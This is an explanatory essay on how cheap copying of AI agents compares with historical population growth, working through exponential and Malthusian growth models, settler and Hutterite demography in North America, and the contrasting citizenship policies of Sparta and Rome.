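# Cheap copying of AI agents and the demographic limits on historical expansion

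## Growth rates, doubling times and the Malthusian limit

An AI agent is a running session of an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, such as fixing a fault in a program or answering a company's mail. The owner of a model can start as many agents from it as the available computers can run, and they all begin with the same skills and dispositions. Historically, peoples, states and sects could grow only by bearing children, attracting migrants or absorbing outsiders, and a newborn took about fifteen or twenty years to become a farmer, a soldier or a parent.

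A trained model is a file of numbers that can be copied to another machine in minutes without any new training. Each running copy, or instance, takes up memory on specialised chips and uses computing power and electricity for every word it produces, so the amount of hardware limits how many copies can work at once.

A lineage here means a line of descent whose members share inherited traits, such as a people with its customs, or the running copies and successors of one AI model family. An expansionist lineage puts an unusually large share of its resources into growing its own numbers, territory or hardware. Whether fast growth favours such lineages depends partly on what was limiting everyone's numbers to begin with.

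### Growth with room and growth without it

A population grows exponentially when it adds the same proportion of itself in every period. If N₀ is the starting number and g the continuous growth rate per year, the number after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × exp(g × t)

where exp is the exponential function. The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at a constant rate, and it equals 0.693 divided by g (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). At a rate of 0.01 a year a population doubles in 69 years, at 0.03 in 23 years, and at 1.0 in a little over eight months.

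Most of the increase comes late. A population of 1,000 settlers that grows at a rate of 0.03 a year reaches about 20,000 after one century and about 400,000 after two.

Nothing multiplies like this for long, and two further quantities describe why. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is the fastest rate at which a population can grow when nothing it needs is scarce. For people it depends on the age at which women start to bear children, the gap between births and the number of children who survive. (Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Malthus both looked to the North American colonies for an example of people growing at close to this rate.) The carrying capacity, K, is the largest population that the available land, food or hardware can support. The logistic equation, the simplest textbook way to combine the two, gives the actual growth rate as

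g = r × (1 − N/K)

so that growth runs at the full intrinsic rate when the land is nearly empty and falls to zero when it is full.

A community of 1,000 people at the edge of an open frontier that could feed a million has filled a thousandth of its capacity. If its intrinsic growth rate, r, is 0.03 a year, it grows at almost exactly that rate. If its people married younger and r rose to 0.06, it would reach 100,000 in roughly half the time. Another million acres would make almost no difference, because the community cannot yet use the land it already has.

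The other community lives in a closed valley whose fields can feed 1,050 people. It grows at about 0.0014 a year and will stop growing once it has added fifty more people. Marrying younger would only add those fifty sooner. Draining a marsh or using a better plough would increase the population much more, because it would raise K and leave room for further growth.

Cheap copying enormously raises the growth rate, r, but doesn't change the carrying capacity, K. A company with idle chips can expand like the frontier settlers, but only for as long as it takes to load the file onto those chips. After that, the number of its agents can grow only as fast as it acquires hardware or finds ways to fit more agents on each chip. Hardware limits them as land limited the people in the valley. More than two centuries ago, Malthus described what happens to a population in that situation.

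### The Malthusian model

Malthus, an English economist, argued in 1798 that population growth would eventually absorb any gain in the food supply. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), the economists Ashraf and Galor set out the argument as a short model with four steps.

**Output.** Output per head is

y = (AX/L)^a

where X is the amount of land, L is the population (strictly, the number of workers) and A is the level of technology, in a broad sense that takes in soil and climate as well as farming methods. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so every extra worker leaves the others with less of it, and y falls as L rises. With a = 0.5, four times as many workers on the same fields produce half as much each.

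Parents spend a fraction γ of their income y on children and consume the rest. In the model, each child has one parent, which simplifies the arithmetic. If a child costs ρ to raise, each adult has γy/ρ surviving children, so richer parents raise more children.

The next generation's population is the current one multiplied by the number of children per adult. When y is greater than ρ/γ, each adult leaves more than one child and the population grows. When y is smaller, it shrinks. In this model, subsistence is ρ/γ, the income that just covers the cost of maintaining one member of the population and raising a replacement. People at this level can be fairly comfortable rather than near starvation. If they marry late and spend little of their income on children, γ is low and the population levels off at a higher income.

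**The steady state.** Population stops changing when y equals ρ/γ. Putting that into the first equation and solving for L gives

L* = (γ/ρ)^(1/a) × AX

The steady-state population is proportional to AX, so doubling either the land or the technology eventually doubles the number of people. Steady-state income per head is ρ/γ, which depends on neither A nor X. A population is Malthusian if it grows until income per head has fallen back to the level at which the population stays constant.

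Suppose a valley holds 100 people at a subsistence income of 1, with a = 0.5, and the people then clear enough forest to double their land. The table shows what happens next.

| Generation after the clearing | Population | Income per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 141 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 168 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 183 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 192 | 1.02 |
| Eventually | 200 | 1.00 |

The generation that cleared the forest is 41 percent richer than its parents. Its grandchildren are 9 percent richer than the generation before the clearing, and after that the gain is hard to notice, but the extra hundred people remain. A plague also raises incomes for a time, because it leaves the survivors with more land each, and their larger families gradually fill the valley again.

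Ashraf and Galor note that the Malthusian result needs only two conditions. Higher income must speed up population growth, and some input to production must be fixed, so that adding workers brings diminishing returns. Neither condition requires the population to be human, so the economist Robin Hanson could apply the argument to copied minds. The second condition is harder to apply to AI because factories can make more chips, whereas land is fixed, and each added chip raises the steady state.

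### Testing the model on fifteen centuries

If the model is right, then before the Industrial Revolution, countries with better land or technology should have had more people per square kilometre but about the same income per head as other countries. Ashraf and Galor tested both predictions for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They took population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's atlas of world population history and income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Their measure of land quality combined the percentage of land that is arable with an index of how well soil and temperature suit farming.

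A simple correlation between technology and population density could run either way, because better ploughs let more people live on the land, but more people may also invent better ploughs. Ashraf and Galor therefore used the number of years since each region took up farming as a stand-in for its technology. They took the idea from Jared Diamond, who argued that early farmers got a head start because they could feed specialists who developed writing, metalwork and states. The dates do seem to track technology. Across 143 countries, a 1 percent longer history of farming went with technology in the year 1000 that was 0.37 percent more advanced in communications and 0.38 percent more advanced in transport, but only 0.07 percent more advanced in industry.

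The prediction about density held up well. With land quality, latitude, access to water and continent held constant, a 1 percent longer history of farming was associated with a population density 1.09 percent higher in 1500, 1.48 percent higher in 1000 and 1.93 percent higher in the year 1. Better land also raised density in all three years. For 1500, these variables together accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the logarithm of density among 147 countries.

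Some hidden factor might still have caused both early farming and dense settlement. To address this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that prehistoric people could have domesticated. Those species affected when farming began, but they should have had no other influence on population density thousands of years later. When Ashraf and Galor used only the differences in timing that these species can explain, the estimated effect on density in 1500 was 2.08 percent, compared with 1.39 percent in an ordinary regression on the same 96 countries. They attribute the difference to errors in the farming dates, which lowered the ordinary estimate.

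Maddison's income figures exist for far fewer countries, so Ashraf and Galor ran the density and income regressions on the same small group in each year to make the comparison fair. The table gives the percentage change associated with a 1 percent increase in each cause.

| Year | Countries | Longer farming history: density | Longer farming history: income | Better land: density | Better land: income |
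|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 29 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

All the effects on density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. The pattern stayed the same when Ashraf and Galor replaced the farming dates with a direct index of technology in the years 1 and 1000. They also looked at changes over time, to remove the effect of permanent differences between countries. Places whose technology had advanced more between 1000 BCE and the year 1 saw a significant change in density over the next thousand years, and relatively little change in income.

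The evidence on income is weaker, though. With only around thirty countries, the estimates are imprecise. The margin of error for 1500 allows an income effect of about 0.4, which would be modest next to 1.34 but not negligible. The sample was also too small to run the check with wild species on income, so the causal evidence covers only density.

### Two objections

The source of the income figures is a more worrying problem. Nobody kept national accounts in the year 1000. If Maddison filled the gaps by assuming that people everywhere lived close to subsistence, then a test on his figures would only reproduce that assumption.

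To address this, Ashraf and Galor pointed out that Maddison's incomes for 1500 differ considerably between countries, and that most countries' figures change between 1000 and 1500, which is odd if he was assuming stagnation. They then repeated the income regressions, giving less weight to countries that shared an identical income figure, since those figures are the most likely to be guesses. In another version they gave more weight to populous countries, which should have made an income effect easier to find. The estimates for farming history rose somewhat, to between 0.12 and 0.29 in every year and version, and those for the year 1000 became significant at the lenient 10 percent level. Most were still far smaller than the effects on density.

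This is a decent answer for income, but it does not address a similar weakness in the population figures. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their numbers for Poland before the fourteenth century rest on general ideas about likely densities, and that they had no data from which to calculate the Maghreb's population before the nineteenth. Where they estimated a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had, they built some of the link between technology and density into the data. Many of the "countries" are also parts of larger regions, to which Ashraf and Galor assigned a uniform density. It seems reasonable to trust the broad contrast between density and income and to put little weight on the exact coefficients.

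The other objection is that the model gets history wrong. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, faced this objection when he defended his book *A Farewell to Alms* against four reviewers. His reply, *In defense of the Malthusian interpretation of history* (Clark 2008), reports that George Grantham and Gunnar Persson held that the model had proved inapplicable to pre-industrial Europe, and that Persson and Hans-Joachim Voth held that world incomes rose between the Stone Age and 1800. If incomes could stay above subsistence for centuries, the theory would be in doubt.

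The best reply uses evidence from England, where the records are much better. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) tracked wages and population there from 1250 to 1870. Repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. The Malthusian model predicts this pattern for a country whose technology isn't changing, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero before 1600.

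But recovery was slow. They estimate that doubling real incomes raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. (In the valley example above, doubling income doubles the number of children per adult, which raises growth by about 26 points per decade if generations last thirty years.) As a result, a population hit by plague needed more than a hundred years to make up half the loss. Earlier estimates for England by other researchers put this half-life at 107 and 431 years.

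So the critics are right that incomes could stay well above subsistence for a long time. Bouscasse and colleagues show that modest productivity improvements, sustained over a few centuries, can outweigh the weak Malthusian pressure on wages and hold them at several times their level in other periods. Once the improvements stop, wages fall again over several centuries. The Malthusian limit was real in England, but it acted so slowly that a historian who looked at any one century could easily miss it.

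People have a low intrinsic growth rate, and English families did not come close to reaching it even when wages were high, so the country could go for generations with fewer people than its land would support. A population of software copies has no such lag. If a power cut stops half the agents in a data centre, the operator can restart them soon after the power returns.

### How a difference in growth rates becomes a change in share

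So far there has been one population in the valley. With two lineages the interesting quantity is the share each of them holds, and it depends only on the difference between their growth rates. If lineage 1 grows at g₁ and lineage 2 at g₂, dividing one exponential by the other gives

N₁(t)/N₂(t) = N₁(0)/N₂(0) × exp((g₁ − g₂) × t)

Growth common to both lineages does not affect their relative shares. A lineage growing at 0.03 beside a neighbour growing at 0.02 gains share just as fast as one that holds steady while its neighbour shrinks at 0.01.

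Suppose the faster lineage starts with 1 percent of the total. To hold half, its ratio to the rest must rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, which is a 99-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6 divided by the difference in growth rates.

| Advantage in growth rate, per year | Time for the ratio to double | From 1% to half | From 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 years | 4,600 years | 9,200 years |
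| 0.01 | 69 years | 460 years | 920 years |
| 0.1 | 6.9 years | 46 years | 92 years |
| 1.0 | 8.3 months | 4.6 years | 9.2 years |

The change is easy to overlook at first. With an advantage of 0.01, a lineage that starts at 1 percent of the total takes 460 years to reach half, and halfway through that period it still holds only about 9 percent. The time needed depends only weakly on the starting share. A lineage that starts at one in a million is ten thousand times smaller but takes only about three times as long to reach half.

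An expansionist lineage can keep growing after the valley is full, as the Malthusian model shows. Suppose two lineages farm the same land with the same skills and earn the same income, but one spends 20 percent of its income on children and the other spends 22 percent. The second is a mild form of the expansionist lineage. At any level of income, it has 1.1 times as many children per adult as the first in each generation. If it starts at 1 percent of the population, it takes about 48 generations to reach half, or some 1,450 years at thirty years per generation. Because the total population can hardly rise, the second lineage grows at the expense of its neighbours, who fall below one surviving child per adult and dwindle.

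The neighbours' income falls too. Once the more fertile lineage has taken over the valley, subsistence income is about 9 percent lower than before and, with a = 0.5, the population is 21 percent larger. On their own, the neighbours could have lived comfortably at the old income indefinitely. A lineage that puts more of its resources into growth can therefore take over even a full valley, as long as it has equal access to the land and its children do the same.

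The example uses births because the Malthusian model does, but the arithmetic of shares is the same whatever causes the difference in growth rates. Lower child mortality, a steady stream of converts, the adoption of captives or a bigger budget for chips would produce the same curve if they gave the same advantage. The formula also assumes that the advantage lasts, which was hard for human groups to achieve. Over 460 years, or about fifteen generations, children marry out, neighbours take up the customs that made the group grow, and an epidemic or a lost war can wipe out the gain. An advantage of 1.0 a year, which no human population has come near through births alone, would produce the same change in share in less than five years.

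## Settlers in North America and the Hutterites: growth by births and migration

The Hutterites, a religious community of farmers on the North American plains, grew at about 4 percent a year for most of a century, almost entirely through births. The United States grew at about 3 percent a year between 1790 and 1860, including immigration. Both had room to expand, so these rates roughly indicate the intrinsic growth rate, r, for people.

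### The ceiling on growth by births

Growth by births depends on two quantities. R₀ is the number of daughters per woman who survive to become mothers, and T is the mean age at which women have their children. (Demographers usually count daughters because only women bear the next generation.) In T years one generation of women gives way to another that is R₀ times as large, so for steady growth at a rate r

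exp(r × T) = R₀

and taking logarithms gives

r = ln(R₀)/T

If women have eight children each, half of them girls, and 80% of the girls live to become mothers, then R₀ is 3.2. With T at 28 years, r is ln(3.2)/28, or about 0.042 a year, and the population doubles in about 17 years. In this formula, every birth is counted as if the mother were exactly 28. Daughters born earlier start their own families earlier, which raises the true rate by about a tenth of a percentage point.

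| Surviving daughters per woman | Mean age at motherhood | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 28 | 0.8% | 87 years |
| 2 | 28 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 3.2 | 28 | 4.2% | 17 years |
| 6.4 | 28 | 6.6% | 10 years |
| 3.2 | 14 | 8.3% | 8 years |

In the past, most of humanity was roughly in the top row, at best. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* estimates that Neolithic women had four to six children on average, at least half of whom died before reaching reproductive age.

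No population could reach the bottom two rows. To have 6.4 surviving daughters, the average woman would need about thirteen children, and every girl would have to survive. Even then, the population would take ten years to double. Because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of R₀, each extra child adds less to it than the one before. Halving T would raise the growth rate more, but a mean age at childbirth of 14 is not feasible. Raising R₀ also tends to raise T, which slows growth, because a woman who has a ninth or tenth child usually has it late in life.

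### The Hutterites

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, members of a Protestant movement that baptises only adults, and they hold their property in common. According to Hostetler's encyclopedia entry *Hutterites*, about 1,265 of them left Russia for what is now South Dakota in 1874, and only 443 chose to live in communal colonies. *Changes in Completed Family Size and Reproductive Span in Anabaptist Populations* (Stevenson, Everson and Crawford, 1989) gives a count of about 22,000 Hutterites in 247 colonies in 1977. That is about fifty times the original 443, or growth of about 4 percent a year.

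Very little of the Hutterites' growth came from outside. They do no missionary work and gain few converts, and Hostetler puts their losses at under 2 percent. Their growth is therefore almost entirely due to births, which is hard to establish in most populations because people come and go.

In their classic 1953 study of Hutterite fertility, Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found a mean family size of 9.4 children, as Stevenson and colleagues report. Others have found slightly higher figures, partly because they counted different groups of women. Felt, Ridley and colleagues (1990), in *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico*, cite a median of 10.4 live births for the Hutterites. They found 9.5 among the Mennonites they studied, with similar gaps between births, so the Hutterites' high fertility was not unique.

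These figures fit the formula fairly well. A mother of 9.4 children has about 4.6 daughters. If she has her children between her early twenties and her early forties, T is nearer 31 than 28. Growth of 4.15 percent a year then requires about 3.6 of her daughters to survive, or nearly four in five.

Demographers treat the Hutterites as the standard for natural fertility, meaning childbearing without deliberate limits. *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* gives two reasons: the Hutterites followed their rule against birth control very strictly until the second half of the twentieth century, and they kept detailed family records, which the colony preachers checked. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers used these records and follow-up interviews to compile complete birth histories for 562 families. Most other societies without contraception had far smaller families, because long breastfeeding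 spaced out births and disease was a constant threat.

Their death rate was just as unusual. Laing (1980), in *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate*, gives 45.9 births per 1,000 people in 1950 and a natural increase (births minus deaths) of 41.5 per 1,000, which leaves only 4.4 deaths per 1,000. Deaths were low partly because a population with so many children has few old people, and partly because of modern medical care, which Time magazine credited when it reported in the 1950s that the Hutterites might be the world's most prolific people. They combined very large families with twentieth-century survival rates, which hardly anyone had done before.

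Still, 4 percent is about the most that a whole community has managed, not a strict biological limit. Hutterite women married at 22 on average in 1950, and if they had married at 17 they would presumably have had another child or two.

A Hutterite colony divides when it reaches 125 to 150 people. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, this happens every 16 years on average, so the number of colonies grew at nearly the same rate as the population. The parent colony pays half the cost of the new one, which needs thousands of acres. Hutterites are pacifists who buy their land, but they put so much into children and new colonies that they count as an expansionist lineage.

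### Franklin, Malthus and the American census

In 1751, Benjamin Franklin estimated in *Observations Concerning the Increase of Mankind, Peopling of Countries, Etc* that there were eight births per marriage in the American colonies. He argued that if half of those children grew up, the number of colonists must double every twenty years.

Franklin slightly overestimated how fast births would double the population. If four children per couple survive, each mother has on average two surviving daughters, so the population doubles once in a generation. Franklin took a generation to be twenty years because he assumed that people married at about twenty. But a woman who marries at twenty and has eight children will have them at an average age nearer thirty, so on his own figures births would double the population in about thirty years.

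Later in the essay he used a more cautious 25 years. *Causes and consequences of population growth*, a study of the essay, quotes his estimate that there were upwards of a million English people in North America, descended from fewer than 80,000 migrants. It adds that he very likely underestimated immigration. Franklin predicted that after another century of doubling the colonists would outnumber the people of England. He turned out to be right. The census of 1850 counted 19.6 million white Americans, and the British census a year later counted 17.9 million people in England and Wales. (As Lohr, in *Benjamin Franklin and Exponential Growth*, points out, Franklin left Native American and Black people out of his reckoning.)

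Franklin thought that Europe was already full and that cheap land in America let people marry young. Malthus used the same evidence in the second chapter of his 1798 essay, and *Population in History*, a collection of essays on historical demography, traces his law of population directly to the American figures. Malthus believed that the northern colonies had doubled every 25 years, "a rapidity of increase probably without parallel in history". The economic historian Michael Haines notes that this implies growth of 2.8 percent a year, which was close to the actual rate.

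Census figures are available from 1790 onward to check this. The table, from Haines's *Components of population growth, by decade*, separates natural increase from net migration. The first three columns of figures are annual rates per 1,000 people.

| Decade | Total growth | Natural increase | Net migration | Migration's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 30.1 | 26.5 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 1800s | 31.0 | 26.9 | 4.2 | 14% |
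| 1810s | 28.6 | 24.7 | 3.9 | 14% |
| 1820s | 28.9 | 26.8 | 2.1 | 7% |
| 1830s | 28.3 | 23.5 | 4.8 | 17% |
| 1840s | 30.7 | 22.4 | 8.3 | 27% |
| 1850s | 30.4 | 20.6 | 9.8 | 32% |

Total growth stayed close to 3 percent a year for seventy years, and the population rose from about 4 million to 31 million. At the 1790s rate, natural increase alone would have doubled the population in 26 years, so Malthus's estimate of a 25-year doubling time was good even without immigrants. By the 1850s, doubling through natural increase alone would have taken about 34 years, and immigration made up the difference.

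Americans in 1800 had about as many babies as people anywhere. Haines (1994), in *The Population of the United States, 1790-1920*, puts the average at over seven live births per woman and the birth rate at about 55 per 1,000, well above the Hutterite rate of 1950. Yet natural increase was only about 27 per 1,000, against 41.5 for the Hutterites, which implies a death rate of around 28 per 1,000, more than six times the Hutterite one. The United States of 1800 fell short of the ceiling because so many people died, and cheap land could do little to lower the death rate.

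### What migration added

Migration's effect on population builds up over time, so it was larger than it appears in the table. With no immigrants after 1790 and the same rates of natural increase, the country would have had about 22 million people in 1860 instead of 31 million. This estimate assumes that residents would have had as many children without the immigrants, which is hard to test.

Only about 10,000 people settled permanently in New France, the French colony along the St Lawrence, in a century and a half. Most of the early settlers were men, and the shortage of women limited births, so the Crown sent some 800 marriageable women between 1663 and 1673 to speed up growth. The colony grew from roughly 15,000 people around 1700 to about 70,000 in the early 1760s, or about 2.5 percent a year. Nearly all of this growth was natural increase.

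New France's population grew at about 2.5 percent a year between 1700 and 1760, which was fast by historical standards and not far behind the British colonies' 3.1 percent. But the British colonies already had about 250,000 people in 1700, roughly seventeen times as many as New France. By 1760 they had about 1.6 million, or twenty-three times as many. The early migrants, who had been having children for several generations by 1700, mattered much more than the difference in growth rates, which would take over a century to double the ratio between the two populations.

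Migration sped up in the nineteenth century. The historian James Belich, in *Replenishing the Earth* (2009), argues that English-speaking settlement went through a series of booms in which the population of a frontier region at least doubled within about ten years. Steamships, canals and railways made it cheaper to move people and goods, and borrowed money paid for towns and farms before there was much to sell. Much of the work in a boom was building for the next arrivals. When the credit ran out, the boom collapsed, and the region recovered by exporting food or raw materials to the old centres.

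The population of Illinois grew from about 157,000 in 1830 to 476,000 in 1840. It grew 11 percent a year, doubling in a little over six years, and births can account for only a fraction of that growth.

But someone who moves from Ohio to Illinois adds one person to Illinois and takes one from Ohio. The United States as a whole grew at 2.8 percent a year in the 1830s, while Illinois grew much faster. Migration can fill a region several times faster than births, but it adds people to the lineage only indirectly, when migrants have more surviving children on new land than they would have had at home. Growth in Illinois also depended on a large population elsewhere that was willing to move.

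### How the land came to be open

Settlers had so much land to take because disease, war and dispossession removed the Native peoples who already lived on it. The Plymouth colonists of 1620 built their town on the site of Patuxet, a Wampanoag village that an epidemic had emptied a few years before. Elsewhere settlers took land by force, or through treaties that they often broke. After Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, the federal government drove tens of thousands of Cherokee, Creek, Choctaw and other people west of the Mississippi, and cotton planters moved onto their land with enslaved workers.

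*Demography and Demographic Trends*, an encyclopedia article, gives growth rates for each group by half-century. The Native American population shrank by about 0.5 percent a year in the eighteenth century and by 0.9 to 1.0 percent a year in the nineteenth, a total fall of about three-quarters between 1700 and 1900. The early figures are rough and leave out the losses before 1700.

Between 1800 and 1850 the white population grew at 3.03 percent a year while the Native population shrank at 0.97 percent, so the ratio between them doubled about every 17 years. Settler growth made up about three-quarters of the difference between the two rates and Native decline a quarter, but these parts were not independent, because the settlers could not have kept up their growth without the land that Native people were losing. In the Malthusian model of the last section, a population can grow without one farmer's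 children taking a neighbour's field, but in North America the settlers' children very often did take their neighbours' land.

Rapid growth also became an argument for taking more land. According to the National Humanities Center's notes on Franklin's essay, Franklin wanted Britain to enlarge the colonies' territory in step with their exponential growth. The growing population needed land to keep growing, and it supplied the people to hold what the colonies had taken. This is fairly good evidence that fast growth can favour a lineage that seeks to expand, although the settlers also had better weapons and benefited from epidemics, and nobody can neatly separate the effects.

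Some of the growth came from forced migration. The Black population of the colonies grew at 4.26 percent a year between 1700 and 1750, slightly faster than the Hutterites and under far worse conditions. Births alone could not have produced that rate, so the slave trade must account for much of it. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, but the Black population still grew at 2.58 percent a year between 1800 and 1850, mostly through births.

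### What held growth back

Even with open land, the time it took to raise children limited how fast settlers could expand. A population that doubles in under 25 years is very young, and in 1800 half of white Americans were under about sixteen. Adults had to feed and teach these children for many years before the children were old enough to farm or become parents.

The main obstacle for migrants was the cost of the passage. Many migrants to the British colonies could not pay it, so they signed indentures, contracts that bound them to work for a master in America, typically for four to seven years. Their masters usually forbade them to marry during that time. A woman who arrived at twenty might not have her first child until her late twenties, so the fare reduced births as well as arrivals. Cheaper crossings later let far more people come, and famine in Ireland drove many to leave in the 1840s.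 Net migration rose from 2.1 per 1,000 in the 1820s to 9.8 in the 1850s, according to Haines.

By then American families were getting smaller. Haines dates the start of the decline to 1800 at the latest, and most of the country was still rural then, so a move to cities and factories cannot be the main cause. The country was not running out of land either. If higher incomes always meant more children, as the simplest Malthusian model assumes, Americans should have kept having large families.

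The Hutterites' birth rate began to fall only around the middle of the twentieth century. Laing found that it dropped from 45.9 per 1,000 in 1950 to 38.4 in 1971. Over the same period, women's average age at marriage rose from 22.0 to 24.9, and the share of women over thirty who had never married rose from 5.4 to 14.8 percent. Natural increase was still about 35.5 per 1,000 in 1971, so the decline was easy to miss at first.

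Stevenson and colleagues collect several explanations. Farmland had become scarce and expensive, and political restrictions made it harder to buy. If a colony can't divide, it can't create new positions of responsibility, and its young men have little to look forward to. Machines had also reduced the need for labour. Some researchers suspected that Hutterites had quietly begun to use birth control, although no evidence for this had been published by 1989.

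The decline continued. By 1990 Hutterite women were having only 4.8 children each, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*, and more people were leaving. The population still grew 2.8 percent a year, from about 22,000 in 1977 to 31,521 in 1990, partly because so many young people were reaching childbearing age. It then grew about 1.8 percent a year, to 58,392 in 2024. If it had kept growing at the old rate of 4.15 percent from 1977, it would have reached about 155,000 by then.

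Among other Anabaptists, the Amish and the Old Order Mennonites still double in number about every twenty years. But the Mennonites of Goessel, Kansas, most of them descended from families who left Russia in the same year as the first Hutterites, gave up large families much earlier. Stevenson and colleagues found that Goessel women born in the 1870s averaged 8.4 children, while those born in the 1930s averaged 3.4. The Goessel Mennonites were more open to the outside world than the Hutterites, and within two generations their families were much closer in size to those of their neighbours. Of the 32 women born in the 1940s who answered a question about the contraceptive pill, 94 percent had used it.

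## Rome and Sparta: growth by admitting outsiders, and decline without it

The Mennonites of Goessel became more like their neighbours within two generations. A state can grow by the opposite process, admitting its neighbours as members who take on its duties and customs. Its numbers then no longer depend on its own births. Rome grew this way for centuries. Sparta, for a time the strongest state in Greece, admitted almost nobody and removed many of its own citizens' sons from the citizen roll. Between 480 and 371 BC it lost about seven-eighths of its citizens.

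Like migration, admission moves people from one group to another. When Rome gave citizenship to a man from Samnium, the population of Italy stayed the same.

### Sparta's shrinking citizen body

To be a full citizen of Sparta, or Spartiate, a man had to be the son of citizen parents, complete a harsh state upbringing that began at age seven, and then win election to a mess, a dining group of about fifteen men. He owed the mess a fixed share of barley, wine, cheese and figs. The food came from his land, which helots farmed. Helots were the people of Laconia and Messenia whom Sparta had conquered and kept as serfs.

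A Spartan who couldn't contribute his share to the common meals lost his citizenship. Aristotle thought this a mistake and preferred the Cretan system, which fed citizens from public land (*Politics*, excerpted in the Ancient History Sourcebook as *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution, c. 340 BCE*).

The starting figure for Sparta's decline comes from Herodotus. In the translation on Perseids, a digital library of classical texts, the exiled Spartan king Demaratus tells the Persian king Xerxes in 480 BC that Sparta has about 8,000 men. This is a round number in a speech that Herodotus wrote decades later, but it fits his report that 5,000 Spartiates marched to Plataea the following year, since some men always stayed at home.

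Aristotle wrote that the number of Spartan citizens eventually fell below 1,000, although the country could support 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 heavy infantry. Xenophon, who knew Sparta's leaders personally, reports that about 700 Spartiates fought at Leuctra in 371 BC, where the Thebans beat them, and that about 400 died. Four of Sparta's six regiments were there. If the other two had the same proportion of Spartiates, Sparta had about 1,050 of fighting age before the battle and 650 after it, so Aristotle's figure looks about right.

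A fall from 8,000 to 1,000 in 109 years is a decline of 1.9 percent a year, which halves a population every 36 years.

### Why the numbers fell

Leuctra came at the end of this decline, so it can't have caused most of it, but Sparta had fought many earlier wars. Decety (2020), in *Attrition-based Oliganthrôpia Revisited*, argues that deaths in war were the main cause. He added up his estimates of the losses in thirty engagements. By his figures, combat deaths account for 22 to 44 percent of the decline if we use the median of five other historians' estimates, and 34 to 68 percent if we use the smallest.

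To explain the rest, Decety assumes another 2,000 deaths from the great earthquake of the 460s and the fighting around that time. This brings his total to 4,175, close to the smallest estimate of 4,124, but the match depends heavily on the 2,000 he chose to add. He also used a loss of exactly 5 percent for ten of the thirty engagements. War clearly mattered, but a population with a healthy birth rate and spare land should have made up at least part of such losses over a century.

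Aristotle blamed Sparta's decline on its property laws. Custom made it shameful to sell an inheritance, but anyone could give land away or leave it to whomever he liked, and families gave large dowries. Women came to hold nearly two-fifths of the country, and much of the land passed to a few rich households.

Suppose a Spartan citizen owns one and a half times the land he needs to pay his dues, and his two sons divide it equally. Each inherits three-quarters of what he needs, so neither can be a citizen. If the father had raised only one son, that son could have been one. The law encouraged larger families when smaller ones were needed, excusing a father of three sons from military service and a father of four from all public burdens. Aristotle saw that, with the land so unequally divided, many of the extra children were bound to become poor.

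In Malthusian terms, the limit on the number of Spartiates was the number of estates large enough to pay the dues, which was far below the number of people the land could feed.

Land concentration probably began before 480 BC. According to the blog Sparta Reconsidered (2014), the historian Stephen Hodkinson built demographic models in which inheritance by women concentrated wealth over seven generations. That is roughly two centuries, but the recorded decline took little more than one century. ACOUP's *This. Isn’t. Sparta. Part IV* (2019), by the historian Bret Devereaux, finds good evidence that Spartan citizens had always differed greatly in wealth, so concentration could have started early.

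Some modern scholars think that rich Spartan families stopped at one heir to keep their estates whole. Doran argues in *Demographic Fluctuation and Institutional Response in Sparta* that the demotion of citizens and deliberate limits on births do not fully explain the decline. In his view, Sparta's unusual customs of marriage and reproduction had worked well enough earlier but made recovery very difficult after the earthquake.

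All these causes reduced the number of citizens, and Sparta could have offset any of them by admitting more men to citizenship. Around 399 BC Cinadon, who was planning a revolt, took a friend to the marketplace and told him to count the citizens. There were about 40 among some 4,000 people. Engelsberg Ideas' *Sparta’s Self-inflicted Wound* sensibly concludes that Sparta had plenty of men and was short only of full citizens.

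From the 420s BC, Sparta freed helots who served as heavy infantry, but it never gave them full citizenship. King Agesilaus took 2,000 freed helots and only 30 Spartiates to Asia in 396. Aristotle mentions a tradition that Sparta's early kings had admitted outsiders and so avoided a shortage of men despite their long wars, though he doesn't vouch for it.

Sparta's shrinking citizen body seems to have made it more inclined to expand. According to Doran, fifth-century Sparta was cautious and tried to keep what it had until late in its war with Athens. The admiral Lysander then planned an overseas empire that could work only with soldiers from outside the citizen class. If Doran is right, these soldiers made expansion possible and also changed Sparta's aims.

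### How Rome added people

Rome defeated its Latin neighbours in a war from 340 to 338 BC. In Livy's account of the settlement, Rome gave full citizenship to Lanuvium, Aricia and several other towns. Capua and others received citizenship without the vote, which still obliged their men to pay taxes and serve in the army. Tibur and Praeneste lost land but remained allies. The remaining Latin towns could no longer trade, marry or hold councils with one another.

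Over the next seventy years Rome extended the system to most of Italy. The allies ran their own affairs and paid no regular tribute, but they had to send soldiers whenever Rome called for them. Rome could profit from this arrangement only by going to war, and each victory brought more allies. This cycle of war and new allies is the system's best fit with an expansionist lineage.

Romans also freed many slaves, and a slave whom a citizen formally freed became a citizen too. In a letter to the city of Larissa in 215 BC, King Philip V of Macedon recommended the practice, and claimed that it had helped the Romans to send out colonies to nearly seventy places. (He also thought freed slaves could hold office. In practice, that was usually open only to their sons.)

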